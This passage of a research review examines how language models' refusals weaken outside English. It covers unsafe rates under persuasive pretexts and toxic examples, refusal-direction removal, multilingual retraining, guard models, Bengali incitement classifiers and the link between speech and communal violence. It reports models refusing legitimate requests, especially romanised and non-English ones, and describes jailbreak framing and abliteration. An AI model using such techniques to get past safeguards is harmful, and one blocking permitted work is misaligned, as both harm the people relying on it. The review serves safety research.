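For plain requests, every model had its lowest unsafe rate in English. Averaged over the six models, the rate was 11% in English and 45% in Tamil. The toxic examples raised these averages only slightly, to 15% and 48%, and left the gap at about 33 points. In 12 of the 30 cells the examples lowered the rate, perhaps because their open hatefulness made the request easier to recognise as harmful. Being built for Southeast Asian languages did not reliably make SEA-LION and SeaLLM safer in those languages.

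The result was different in a second task, where the model had to reply to a hateful remark in a conversation. It usually wrote a harmless reply. For plain requests, the average hateful rate was 0.6% in English and 4.5% in Tamil. After two toxic examples, the rates rose to 2.6% and 21%, widening the gap from 4 points to 18. SEA-LION's Tamil rate rose from 0.1% to 58%, which accounts for much of the wider gap, but the gap still more than doubles without that model. GPT-4o Mini stayed below 1% in all five languages.

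So the same kind of manipulation widened the gap in a task where refusals and polite replies mostly held up, and barely changed it in one where models had already failed often. That is a plausible pattern, but several features of the experiment make individual cells unreliable:

- The English statements appear to come from HateCheck, an older English collection, and the others from its Singaporean adaptation, so local content probably changes along with language.
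- The published templates give the instruction in English even when the statement is in Tamil, so the non-English requests are really mixed-language ones.
- Mistral wrote hateful Tamil posts 60% of the time with no examples or two, and exactly 0% of the time with one, three or five. A rate of exactly zero over 1,871 statements looks more like broken output or a scoring fault than a change of behaviour.
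- GPT-4o Mini labelled all the responses, including its own. It agreed with people on 93% of a sample of 400, and its accuracy on existing hate speech sets was lower in Malay and Tamil (93–94%) than in English (99%).

Hu and colleagues measured hate speech, so a post that insults a group counts as much as one that urges an attack. The task still resembles a realistic misuse, because a person spreading hatred before a riot may already have the message and want only a version that others will share.

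### Persuasive pretexts in four Indian languages

In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests of adversarial framing. They took 300 harmful questions in ten categories, had GPT-5.1 rewrite each under six kinds of persuasive pretext, and machine-translated the results into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. They gave the resulting 7,200 prompts to five open-weight models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the responses from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as unsafe.

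| Language | All ten categories | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 72% | 49% |
| Marathi | 67% | 50% |
| Bengali | 66% | 47% |
| Punjabi | 59% | 39% |

Under persuasive framing, the overall unsafe rate for this group of models was 66% in English, almost the same as the average for the four Indian languages.

Hindi has the highest average unsafe rate mostly because of one model, Llama-3-Nanda 10B, which its developers trained mainly on Hindi and English. Its unsafe rate was 68% in Hindi and only 26% in Bengali. Without this model, Bengali has the highest average, at 76%, followed by Marathi at 74% and Hindi at 73%. Punjabi remains lowest, but Mondal and colleagues warn that this may reflect the models' weaker Punjabi rather than better safety.

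The researchers measured the effect of the pretexts by comparing framed requests with plain ones in three of the models. Averaged over the Indian languages, framing raised the unsafe rate by 32 points for Gemma 3 4B, 39 points for Qwen3 8B and 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Subtracting these increases from the framed rates gives plain rates of roughly 42%, 39% and 58%. Llama's rate rose least because it already complied with most plain requests, a milder form of the ceiling effect. The comparison covers only the Indian languages, so it can't show whether framing raises the unsafe rate more in them than in English.

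Hate speech had the lowest unsafe rate of the ten categories in every language. Mondal and colleagues suggest that models recognise it more easily because its definition is clearer and developers have well-established guidelines for it. But the category has only 30 distinct questions and combines incitement with other hateful material. Human labellers also rated fewer responses unsafe than Gemini did, by 4 to 8 points in each language, so the true rates may be a little lower.

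Two better-defended models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o Mini, were tested only on the prompts about physical harm. Each had an average unsafe rate of about 46%, well below the smaller models' rates for the same category. GPT-4o Mini still refused enough prompts for its unsafe rate to differ substantially between languages, at 35% in Hindi and 53% in Bengali.

### Disinformation in two countries

*Anecdoctoring* (Cuevas, Dash and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest apparent evidence that manipulation affects the unsafe rate far more than language does. The researchers collected 9,815 false or misleading claims from fact-checking websites in the United States and India, grouped related claims into 501 narratives, and used an automated system to turn each narrative into a request for a social media post. Because the narratives were local, they needed no translation, and the requests concerned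 real disputes in each country. The table gives the unsafe rates.

| Model | English, US | Spanish, US | English, India | Hindi, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 95% | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 55% | 86% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 18% | 36% | 39% |

The rates for the two OpenAI models vary little across languages. Those for Llama 3.1 70B vary a good deal, and its lowest rate is in Spanish, not English. Cuevas and colleagues suggest that the small differences may reflect a general lack of defences rather than safeguards that work equally well in every language, and that stronger defences would allow larger differences between languages.

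A further experiment supports this. When the researchers changed the kind of text that each request asked for, the average unsafe rate of Llama 3.1 8B, the best-defended of the four models, barely moved, from 31% to 30%. But its rate in Hindi rose from 39% to 72%, while its rates in English fell to 7% for American narratives and 22% for Indian ones. This small change of format widened a modest gap between Hindi and English to at least 50 points, which the average did not show.

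The high rates are also weaker evidence of manipulation than they seem. When the researchers removed the controversial framing, GPT-4o still complied with 70–82% of the requests. Its defences against disinformation were already weak, so the framing had limited room to raise compliance.

Across these experiments, the effect of manipulation seems to be much larger than the gap between languages in models that refuse little. In some models that still refuse often, manipulation seems to reveal or widen that gap. Most of the models are small or several generations old. The second pattern may be more relevant to newer models if they refuse more, but these studies did not test the current leading models.

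### A rate of 100% on harmless tasks

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages. In the free-form track, where models could respond in ordinary prose, the paper's summary reports a success rate of about 1.0 for every model. The detailed results range from 0.934 for Grok 4 to 1.000, with ten of the 12 models at 0.995 or above. Rates this close to the maximum would alone prevent a useful comparison between languages.

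A more serious problem is that the 1.0 is the share of responses without a recognised refusal, so it cannot serve as an unsafe rate. The researchers combined harmless Wikipedia passages with adversarial instructions, searched the responses for refusal phrases, and counted an attack as successful if they found none. A harmless summary of an article about doors would therefore count as a successful attack.

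Scoring with fixed rules takes little compute, gives repeatable results, and avoids relying on a judge model that may be weak in Odia or Nepali. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri used separate word lists for each language and had people check 600 responses, with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect). But such rules can't distinguish compliance from misunderstanding, and the checked responses contained no harmful material, so the check could not test how well the rules detect it.

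The free-form track included 60 harmful requests without any manipulation, and models failed to refuse between 12% and 21% of them. The track has no corresponding figure for harmful requests under attack. The 60 requests concern chemical and biological hazards and unauthorised access, not incitement.

A separate track compared scripts using harmless tasks that required a structured response. The success rate was 76% for native scripts, 42% for romanised text and 49% for text that alternated between the two by line. The lower rate for romanised text mostly means that models refused, abstained or broke the required format more often when they should have helped. For people who normally write Urdu or Bengali in Roman letters, this is closer to over-refusal than to protection. The researchers also produced the romanised text with software, whose regular spelling differs from the way people type.

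### The share that concerns incitement

None of the four studies gives an unsafe rate for incitement. SGToxicGuard is entirely about hate speech. Only 720 of the 7,200 prompts in *IndicSafeEval* concern hate speech, and the headline rates combine them with fraud, malware and seven other categories. Cuevas and colleagues studied disinformation, which can include a rumour meant to start a riot but covers much else. One response they scored as a success was a flattering story about a politician rescuing people after a bridge collapse. *IndicJR* has nothing on communal hatred, although Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had drawn on communal misinformation from messaging platforms for the IndicSafe prompts.

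Models resisted pretexts best when the request was for hate speech, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini wrote most of the false stories that Cuevas and colleagues requested. The studies used different models and methods, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but the pattern is the same as in the European-language tests of plain requests. Someone trying to incite violence may therefore find a false rumour easier to obtain than open hatred, with or without a pretext.

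Cuevas and colleagues found that the Indian requests that models refused mostly concerned religious and ethno-nationalist narratives, including conflict between Hindus and Muslims. But GPT-4o failed to produce the requested disinformation for only about eight of the 149 Hindi narratives, so it refused few, if any, communal stories.

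## Why refusals weaken between languages, and what training and filters repair

The usual explanation for why refusals weaken outside English is that most safety training examples are in English. Researchers have also blamed the way models split up words, weak comprehension, and an internal refusal signal that only partly carries over from English. These explanations overlap, because a language with little text online tends to have all of these problems, but each can be tested.

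### Too few safety examples

A model learns to refuse from examples. If nearly all of them are in English, it has to apply what it learned in English to a request in Hausa. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, surveyed nearly 300 papers from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Papers that covered only English outnumbered all other safety papers by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, and even Chinese, the second most studied language, received about a tenth as much attention as English. Of 24 leading chatbots at the time with published technical reports, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and red-teaming in several languages.

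This evidence is indirect because it comes from counts of publications and disclosures, not training examples. A better test is to add safety examples in the neglected language. If refusals don't improve, a shortage of examples can't be the whole problem. *The Language Barrier* (2024) describes such a test, in which researchers trained a model on translated human preference data. Training in high-resource languages made the model less harmful, but training in low-resource languages helped little or not at all. A model may need to know a language reasonably well before safety examples in it help much. Poor translations could also have made the examples less useful.

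### Words in fragments

Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens. Common English words usually stay whole. A word in a language that was rare in the data used to build the tokeniser may break into many short pieces, and it may break differently with each grammatical ending. The model then has less chance to learn that all these forms refer to the same act, such as burning down a house.

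Lemofouet and colleagues list fragmentation among the causes of weak refusals, particularly in languages with rich grammar or under-represented scripts, but they give no measurements. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) was not designed to study tokenisers, but it reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses to 2% of harmful requests in Polish, 12–13% in Slovak and Czech, and 34% in Slovenian. All four are Slavic languages with Latin letters and many word endings, so script and grammar are unlikely to explain such a wide range. The amount of available text is a more likely explanation, as Polish has far more speakers than Slovenian. However, more text would also improve the tokeniser, so the comparison doesn't rule out fragmentation. Ruling it out would require training the same model on the same data with two different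 tokenisers and finding no difference in refusals.

### Weaker comprehension

Poor comprehension can lower the unsafe rate, as the Yoruba tests showed. It raises the rate only when the model can write the text but fails to detect what makes it harmful, such as an idiom that turns a complaint into a threat.

Differences in comprehension don't seem to fully explain why a model is less safe in some languages than in others. Llama 3.1 8B scored 50% in Polish and 51% in Czech on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, yet its unsafe rate was nearly six times as high in Czech. However, a knowledge test measures comprehension only roughly, and Krasnodębska and colleagues generated the harmful requests separately in each language, so the two sets may not have been equally difficult.

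*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* describes a more systematic attempt to separate the causes. The researchers gave 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of commercial models, ten times each, and fitted a formula from educational testing to the 1.9 million responses:

*chance of a safe response = σ(a × [(model's general safety + its adjustment for the language) − (prompt's difficulty in English + language's general difficulty + extra difficulty of this prompt in this language)])*

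The function σ turns any number into a probability, and *a* measures how sharply a prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose *a* is 1 and the rest of the bracket comes to 2 in English, which gives an 88% chance of a safe response. If another language makes every prompt 0.4 harder and this prompt a further 0.6 harder, the bracket falls to 1 and the chance falls to 73%.

The last term mattered most in the languages with the least text. In Javanese, 44% of prompts were harder than the language's general effect would predict, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in the other languages. The worst cases were mostly about theft and weapons, while prompts about discrimination transferred better. That is mildly encouraging for incitement, which the main results don't single out. Models also answered less consistently in low-resource languages when the researchers repeated a prompt.

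Misunderstanding explained little of the pattern in these commercial models. The researchers suspected it in xAI's Grok models, but when they checked those models' safe responses, they found it in only 2.2% of cases. Correcting for it changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. Misunderstanding clearly explains more in small open-weight models working in Yoruba or Amharic.

### A weak refusal signal

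The African-language tests measured an internal direction linked to refusal. Removing that direction from a model's weights, a procedure called abliteration, makes the model comply with most harmful requests. If each language had its own refusal mechanism, removing one direction should affect only some languages.

In the models that Krasnodębska and colleagues used, it affected all twelve languages tested. The 8B model's unsafe rate rose from under 1% to 75% in English and from 35% to 54% in Latvian. Lemofouet and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who found a refusal direction shared across languages with safety training. This is compatible with Oppong and colleagues' finding that harmful prompts in Hausa and Amharic barely move a model along the English direction. All languages may share the mechanism, but a request in Hausa may trigger it too weakly to cause a refusal.

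*MPO* (2025) found a similar weakness by translating 100 pairs of safe and unsafe responses and calculating how strongly three small models preferred the safe one. The preference was significantly weaker in lower-resource languages, and its strength partly corresponded to how often the models responded unsafely.

On this account, strengthening the signal in the weaker language should restore refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues review several methods that do something like this without retraining the whole model. The methods edit a small share of the weights, transplant layers from a safer model, or steer the components responsible for harmful output in one language. All of them reduced harmful responses while largely preserving general ability. The results support the explanation, but an edit that made a model refuse more requests of every kind would also reduce harmful responses, and the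 review's summaries don't mention tests on harmless requests.

A shared mechanism would also make research on other harms more relevant to incitement. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* reports that models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others too. This pattern was strong in the paper's main test set but borderline in a second one, so a model could still be particularly weak at refusing incitement.

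### Models that are least safe in English

English had the highest unsafe rate in 22 of the 61 configurations, although under all four explanations it should be the safest language, since it has the most text, the most safety examples and the best tokenisation. The 22 were all 16 configurations from Grok, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Anthropic. Grok's average unsafe rate across its configurations was 22% in English and 12% in Bengali.

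The prompts were written in English, which might have made them more effective in English, but the reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on another test set that researchers had translated differently. The reversal also varied by developer. A developer's choices about how permissive to make a model can evidently outweigh the disadvantages of a low-resource language. The four explanations are therefore best treated as reasons a gap may appear, and their importance depends on the model.

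### Training in twelve languages

The direct repair is to teach the model to refuse in more languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this in English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian:

1. Language models wrote harmful requests in each language, covering 14 categories of harm and 10 styles. The researchers kept only those that two guard models both labelled harmful.
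2. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a refusal for each request, and a version of it without the refusal direction wrote a harmful response.
3. The researchers took 8B and 70B Llama models from which another developer had removed the refusal direction. They trained them with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the refusal more probable relative to the harmful response.
4. They tested the models on 1,400 new requests per language. Two guard models labelled the responses, and GPT-4o Mini settled disagreements.

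The table shows average unsafe rates. The paper classifies the first six languages as high-resource and the last six as low-resource, although even Latvian has much more text online than most of the world's languages.

| Model | 8B: high-resource | 8B: low-resource | 70B: high-resource | 70B: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's release | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Refusals removed | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
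| Retrained on all 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Retrained on the six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| Retrained on English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on all except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

Every form of retraining worked well. The unsafe rate of Meta's 8B release was highest in Latvian, at 35%, and training on all twelve languages cut it to 9%. For the 70B model, training in every language was clearly better than training only in English, which left the unsafe rate at 20% in Slovenian and 14% in Slovak.

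Krasnodębska and colleagues state that training on all twelve languages gave the lowest unsafe rates for both model sizes, but their figures show this only for the 70B model. The 8B model did slightly better when trained on English examples alone. In separate runs on single languages, English examples reduced its unsafe rate in Latvian a little more than Latvian examples did, to 6% compared with 8%. This counts against the idea that a model must see refusals in every language. However, these models had learned to refuse before someone removed the ability, so a few thousand English examples may have restored earlier training that a new model wouldn't have.

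English-only training also made the 8B model much less likely to reply in the language of the question, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The twelve-language training set had twelve times as many examples as the English one, so some of the 70B model's improvement may be due to the extra examples rather than the extra languages.

The test requests came from the same process as the training requests, so the results probably look better than they would in ordinary use. On two outside tests of toxic language, the unsafe rate fell from about 20% to under 5%. Hate is one of the 14 categories, but incitement has no category of its own, so the study can't show whether the trained models would refuse to write a rumour that calls for revenge.

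Later changes can undo such training. Lemofouet and colleagues cite an experiment in which teaching an aligned model a new language with harmless material weakened its refusals. This is a particular risk for groups that adapt an English-centred model to a local language. Lemofouet and colleagues also review an experiment in which researchers trained multilingual models on refusals copied from an OpenAI model. Ambiguous refusals in the copied data raised the rate of unsafe responses by up to 16.6 percentage points, and filtering them out reduced the increase.

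### Guard models

A developer can also add a filter without changing the chatbot. A guard model scores a text, often separately for each category of harm, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. The guard can screen the request, the chatbot's response or both. For incitement, screening the response has an advantage, because a bland request for a leaflet may produce text that is plainly a call to attack.

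LionGuard 2 is a small guard model built for Singapore. Its developers trained it on local categories of harm and on text in Singlish, and it outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks. They also found that adding carelessly translated training data made it worse. PolyGuard covers 17 languages, and its test set combines real conversations in many languages with machine translations of English prompts that people then checked. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues doesn't break down either model's accuracy by language, and a model that covers 17 languages can still be weak in some of them. WildGuard's near-total failure on Tamil, mentioned earlier, shows that a guard model can do well in one language and very badly in another.

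One way around the problem is to translate the text into English and classify the translation. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which this outperformed multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. The method is reasonable for open abuse but less suited to incitement, because translation may turn a coded local term into an ordinary word before the text is classified.

A guard model is also a language model, usually trained with the same shortage of text and labelled examples. Suppose a chatbot complies with 20% of requests for incitement, and its guard misses 40% of inciting text. If their mistakes are unrelated, inciting text reaches the user for 8% of requests. But if both models fail on the same local expressions, the guard could miss everything the chatbot writes, and the rate would stay at 20%. A guard helps most when its developers train it on something the chatbot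 has not learned, such as comments that local people have labelled.

### Recognising incitement in Bengali

This is difficult even in Bengali, a language with many speakers and several research groups. A 2023 competition asked teams to detect text that incites violence in YouTube comments about nine violent incidents in Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. The labels were direct violence (such as threats of vandalism or deportation), passive violence (including derogatory and abusive remarks) and non-violence. The training set had only 2,700 comments, about 15% of them labelled as direct violence.

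In *Mavericks at BLP-2023 Task 1*, Page, Mangalvedhekar and colleagues (2023) tested five models, including some trained mainly on Bengali and others trained on many languages. BanglaBERT, a Bengali model, did best, with an average F1 score of 0.733 across the three labels. The best multilingual model, which covers 16 Indian languages and English, scored 0.720. Combining all five by majority vote gave 0.737, which put the team tenth. BanglaBERT's score fell from 0.791 on the data the team used to compare models to 0.733 on new comments from the same collection.

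*VacLM at BLP-2023 Task 1* (Chatterjee, Evenss and Bhattacharyya, 2023) also found that models could detect violence in general but had the most trouble telling direct from passive violence, the distinction that matters most for incitement. A filter with that weakness must either treat insults as calls to attack or let some calls to attack through as insults. *BanglaNLP at BLP-2023 Task 1* (2023) attributes the difficulty to the scarcity of labelled Bengali text and to words that occur in both violent and harmless contexts.

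The later classifier by Khondoker and colleagues has published error rates for each type of communal violence. Recall is the share of relevant comments that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. For violence against religious groups, their best single model had a recall of 43% and a precision of 51%, so for every 100 such comments it would catch 43 and wrongly flag about 41 others. A multilingual model caught 72 out of 100, but its precision was 30%, which means about 168 wrong flags. Some of the wrongly flagged comments were violent in another way.

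Khondoker and colleagues traced part of the problem to BanglaBERT, which represents ordinary words such as "human" and "Bangladesh" as close to religious words such as "Muslim" and "infidel". Labeling was another problem. The researchers reviewed 300 of their best model's mistakes and found that 54 had wrong or doubtful labels.

More local data was the most effective repair. Automatic methods of creating extra examples produced incoherent or inaccurate Bengali, so the researchers labelled 1,794 new comments by hand. The F1 score for violence over language, region or culture, the rarest type, rose from 0 to 0.69. The true improvement is probably smaller. The researchers had used BanglaBERT to find comments to label, so the new comments were likely to be ones it could already detect, and some may also have ended up in the test set.

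### What a stricter filter blocks

People who work against incitement must handle a lot of it. A moderator may ask what a slur means, a journalist may want a summary of an inflammatory sermon, and a translator may need help with a survivor's testimony. Someone writing counter-speech has to mention a rumour to deny it. A filter that reacts to the vocabulary of communal violence will block all of these requests, and the heavy over-refusal in IndicSafe shows that models already make this mistake with ordinary questions.

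Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured whether safety training costs some speakers more than others. They compared four large open-weight models with versions that had lost the refusal direction, using harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. They translated the questions from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. A judge model read each pair of responses and chose the more helpful one. The safety cost in a language L, and the extra cost compared with English, are:

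*cost(L) = share of pairs in which the version without refusals is more helpful*

*extra cost(L) = cost(L) − cost(English)*

Comparing two versions of the same model removes most of the effect of its general weakness in a language. In most cases, safety training reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. In many languages it also improved safety less. Yoon and colleagues call this combination a double penalty. In Chinese, safety improved nearly as much as in English, but most models still lost more helpfulness. Qwen3 32B lost little helpfulness in some languages only because its safety training had little effect there.

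Refusals accounted for most of the loss on the hardest questions. On the easier ones, models refused about as often as the versions without refusals, but their responses were less practical and covered less. Counting only refusals would miss this. The study used machine-translated questions on a range of sensitive subjects and included no Indian or African language, so it doesn't show how large the loss would be for a Bengali moderator.

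An invented example shows how a filter can produce the same double penalty. Suppose a guard model screens 1,000 requests about communal violence in each of two languages. In each language, 100 of the requests ask for incitement and 900 are legitimate. A lower threshold makes the filter stricter.

| Threshold | English: incitement missed | English: legitimate blocked | Local language: incitement missed | Local language: legitimate blocked |
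|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 27 | 30 | 144 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 72 | 15 | 315 |

With the same threshold for both languages, speakers of the local language get less protection from incitement and have more legitimate requests blocked. At 0.5, the filter misses five times as much incitement in their language as in English and blocks more than five times as many legitimate requests. Lowering the local threshold to 0.3 would reduce missed incitement to 15, the same as in English at 0.8, but the filter would then block 35% of legitimate requests in the local language, compared with 1% in English.

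Real incitement requests are probably much rarer than one in ten. If only 10 of the 1,000 local requests were for incitement, a threshold of 0.3 would block about 9 of them, along with about 347 legitimate requests. The operator could send doubtful cases to human reviewers instead of blocking them, but would need enough reviewers who read the language. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a classifier that better separates incitement from legitimate requests, and the Bengali results suggest that this depends on careful labelling by people who know the local conflicts.

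Developers can also hide the problem by averaging scores across languages. Yong and colleagues recommend publishing a model's score in its worst language alongside the average. Their example is Vicuna, an open-weight model from 2023, whose responses were harmless 69% of the time on average across ten languages, but 94% in English and 18% in Bengali. The same recommendation applies to the share of legitimate requests that a filter against incitement blocks, because an operator can reduce missed incitement to almost nothing in any language by blocking nearly every request that mentions the subject.

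## Whether generated text would add to communal violence

High unsafe rates do not by themselves show that language models would make communal violence worse. A text does nothing until somebody sends it to people who believe it and are willing to act. The argument that generated text would add to the violence needs four premises:

1. Inflammatory speech can contribute to violence.
2. Language models make such speech cheaper, faster or more persuasive, especially in languages where it used to be costly to produce.
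3. The material reaches people who are ready to act.
4. Existing moderation does not stop it.

The conclusion is that generated text would add to communal violence. If a mob would have gathered anyway, a chatbot's leaflet did not add to the violence, however vicious it was. The last three premises therefore have to hold for the extra text that models supply, and evidence about inflammatory speech in general supports only the first premise.

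### Hashtags and attacks in India

In *Online speech and communal conflict* (2025), Schutte, Karell and Barrett studied 22.4 million posts from Koo, an Indian network similar to Twitter that was popular with Hindu nationalists. They compared two kinds of hashtag with records of attacks on Muslims and Christians in ten mostly Hindi-speaking states, from September 2020 to February 2022.

The first kind used the phrase *Jai Shri Ram*, "Glory to Lord Ram". Many Indians say it as a peaceful expression of faith, but Hindu nationalists took it up after activists demolished the Babri mosque in 1992, and attackers have since used it as a battle cry. The second kind invoked Kabir, a fifteenth-century saint whose ideas were compatible with both Hinduism and Islam. For each day, the researchers calculated each hashtag's share of all Hindi activity on Koo, then fitted this model:

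*attacks in a state on one day = the state's usual level + that week's level + b × yesterday's Ram share + c × yesterday's Kabir share + controls*

The controls were internet outages and the state of relations with Pakistan. The estimates were 0.163 for *b* and −0.489 for *c*, so attacks were more frequent after days with more Ram hashtags and less frequent after days with more Kabir hashtags.

These coefficients measure changes in the number of attacks per state per day, not percentage changes. The records contain 99 attacks over ten states and 531 days, an average of 0.0186 per state per day. If the Ram share rises by one percentage point, the model predicts 0.0016 more attacks per state the next day, which is about 9% above the average. Across all ten states, that is one more attack for every 61 days with such a rise. The same rise in the Kabir share predicts about 26% fewer attacks, though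 this result lost statistical significance when the researchers extended the data to the end of 2022. The records also count harassment, intimidation and damage to property as attacks, and few of the 99 were the kind of riot that "communal" suggests.

The researchers ran several tests to check whether something else drove both the hashtags and the attacks. Attacks did not predict the next day's hashtags, nor did hashtags about cricket predict attacks. The link appeared only after February 2021, when India's ruling party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), endorsed Koo and the party's supporters joined in large numbers. It also disappeared as internet outages spread through a state, even though the researchers had excluded shutdowns that officials ordered because of communal tension.

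The outage test is the most persuasive of these, but an outage also cuts off messaging apps and news sites, and it may delay or prevent the local reports from which the attack records come. The weekly terms in the model also do not rule out a one-day event, such as a procession, that could produce both slogans and fights. Schutte and colleagues acknowledge that an observational study cannot prove cause.

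Even if the link is causal, training chatbots to refuse harmful requests could not have reduced the speech that accompanied attacks in this study. Most of the Ram posts were devotional and positive in tone, and the researchers did not class them as hate speech or as false. A chatbot would, and should, write such a post for anyone who asked.

Rumours are closer to what a model ought to refuse. In *Beyond Hate Speech*, Mjelva, Schutte and colleagues (2025) ran a survey experiment with 3,075 Hindu social media users and concluded that online rumours can easily stoke tension between groups. An experiment is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but this one measured resentment, and most resentful people never attack anyone.

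### Radio in Rwanda

The best-known case of speech linked to mass violence is Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), the station that called for the extermination of Rwanda's Tutsi in 1994. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much of the killing the station caused. Rwanda is so hilly that one village may receive a signal and the next may not, for reasons that have little to do with politics. He compared the share of each village's area that had reception with the number of residents whom prosecutors later charged with violence, about 509,000 people across all the villages.

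Where reception was one standard deviation higher, 12–13% more people took part. Across the whole country, this means the station accounts for about 51,000 of the accused, or 10%. Among members of militias and other organised groups, it drew in about 6,000 people directly and another 16,000 in neighbouring villages. This suggests that the broadcasts influenced a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited people in person. A second station that did not incite genocide had no such effect.

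Scott Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, had earlier doubted that the station did so much. He had several reasons:

- **Reach:** United Nations figures put radio ownership below 10%, and a technician testified that RTLM had only two transmitters, which would have missed large areas where killing took place.
- **Timing:** The violence began earliest in some of the highest and most mountainous prefectures, where reception should have been poor.
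- **Content:** The most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards, after most of the killing. But only 4 of the 34 surviving transcripts he analysed come from the worst month, so this evidence is thin.
- **Testimony:** Straus surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators. About 15% of those who answered the question said radio had led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most had joined after an official, a local notable or a group of violent men asked them face to face.

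Convicts may lie, but blaming the radio would have been a convenient excuse, so it is telling that few of them used it.

*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) criticises the 10% estimate. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, argues that reception shows who could have listened, not who did. In the median village, only a tenth of the area had a signal. He also found that adding reception to the statistical model did not improve its predictions for villages left out when the model was fitted. This result weakens the estimate but does not refute it, because a real but modest effect can easily fail such a test.

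The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If the 10% estimate is right, 90% of the participation would have happened without the station. Straus concludes that radio had a marginal but real effect, mostly by encouraging hardliners and showing who held power, and Yanagizawa-Drott's results for militias fit a similar account. They disagree about whether an effect on 51,000 people is marginal.

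RTLM also had the government's backing, which no chatbot can supply. Its listeners knew this, and its broadcasts made clear that nobody would punish them for killing Tutsi or taking their property. If that promise accounts for most of the broadcasts' effect, then who was speaking mattered more than how well the message was written, and the station is a poor guide to what an anonymous leaflet could do.

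### Sri Lanka and Ethiopia

The violence in Sri Lanka in March 2018 began when several Muslim men beat a Sinhala truck driver in a road-rage incident. He later died. BuzzFeed News' *We Had To Stop Facebook* reports no sign that they chose him for his ethnicity, but anti-Muslim campaigners spread posts and videos about his death. Mobs then burned mosques and Muslim businesses. At least three people died and 20 were injured, according to The Jakarta Post's *Facebook apologizes for role in 2018 Sri Lanka unrest* (2020).

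Hateful rumours were on Facebook before and during the attacks, but their effect is less certain. Article One, a consultancy that Facebook commissioned to investigate, said only that the rumours "may have contributed" to the violence. One possible contributor was a viral video that falsely claimed to show a Muslim restaurant owner admitting that he put sterilisation pills in the food of Sinhala men. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook deplores misuse of its platform* includes Facebook's apology for "the very real human rights impacts that resulted", which accepts more responsibility than the consultants' wording required.

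In September 2025 Sri Lanka's Human Rights Commission concluded that the attacks around the town of Digana were planned. Newsnow.lk's *Carefully organised attack as of 1915 Riots* and The Island's *Attacks on Muslims in Digana premeditated* (2025) report that the commission found police had promptly arrested the suspects in the assault, and that organised groups then set off wider violence by spreading false claims that police had not acted.

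That finding supports the first premise, since a false claim helped to turn one death into many attacks. The claim, "The police have done nothing", was also short enough for any Sinhala speaker to type in a few seconds. If it worked, that was because organised groups were ready to spread it and act on it.

The evidence from Ethiopia's war in Tigray, which began in November 2020, is harder to assess because the best-known claim about Facebook comes from a lawsuit. In November 2021, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, outside his home in Bahir Dar. His son and others sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya the following year. They allege that posts on Facebook named the professor and made false accusations against him, and that Meta failed to remove them in time although his son had reported them. In April 2025 a Kenyan court ruled that it could hear the case, but it did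 not decide whether the posts led to the killing.

If the allegation is true, the dangerous part of the posts was a name and a few local details. RTLM likewise contributed most directly to killings when it broadcast the names and whereabouts of people whom attackers then went to find. A language model would have had to get that information from the user.

### Persuasion by chatbot

Strong evidence supports the second premise, though most of it concerns other kinds of persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid people to hold typed conversations with either a leading AI model or a human persuader. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader shifted their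 ratings, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | 13.9 points |

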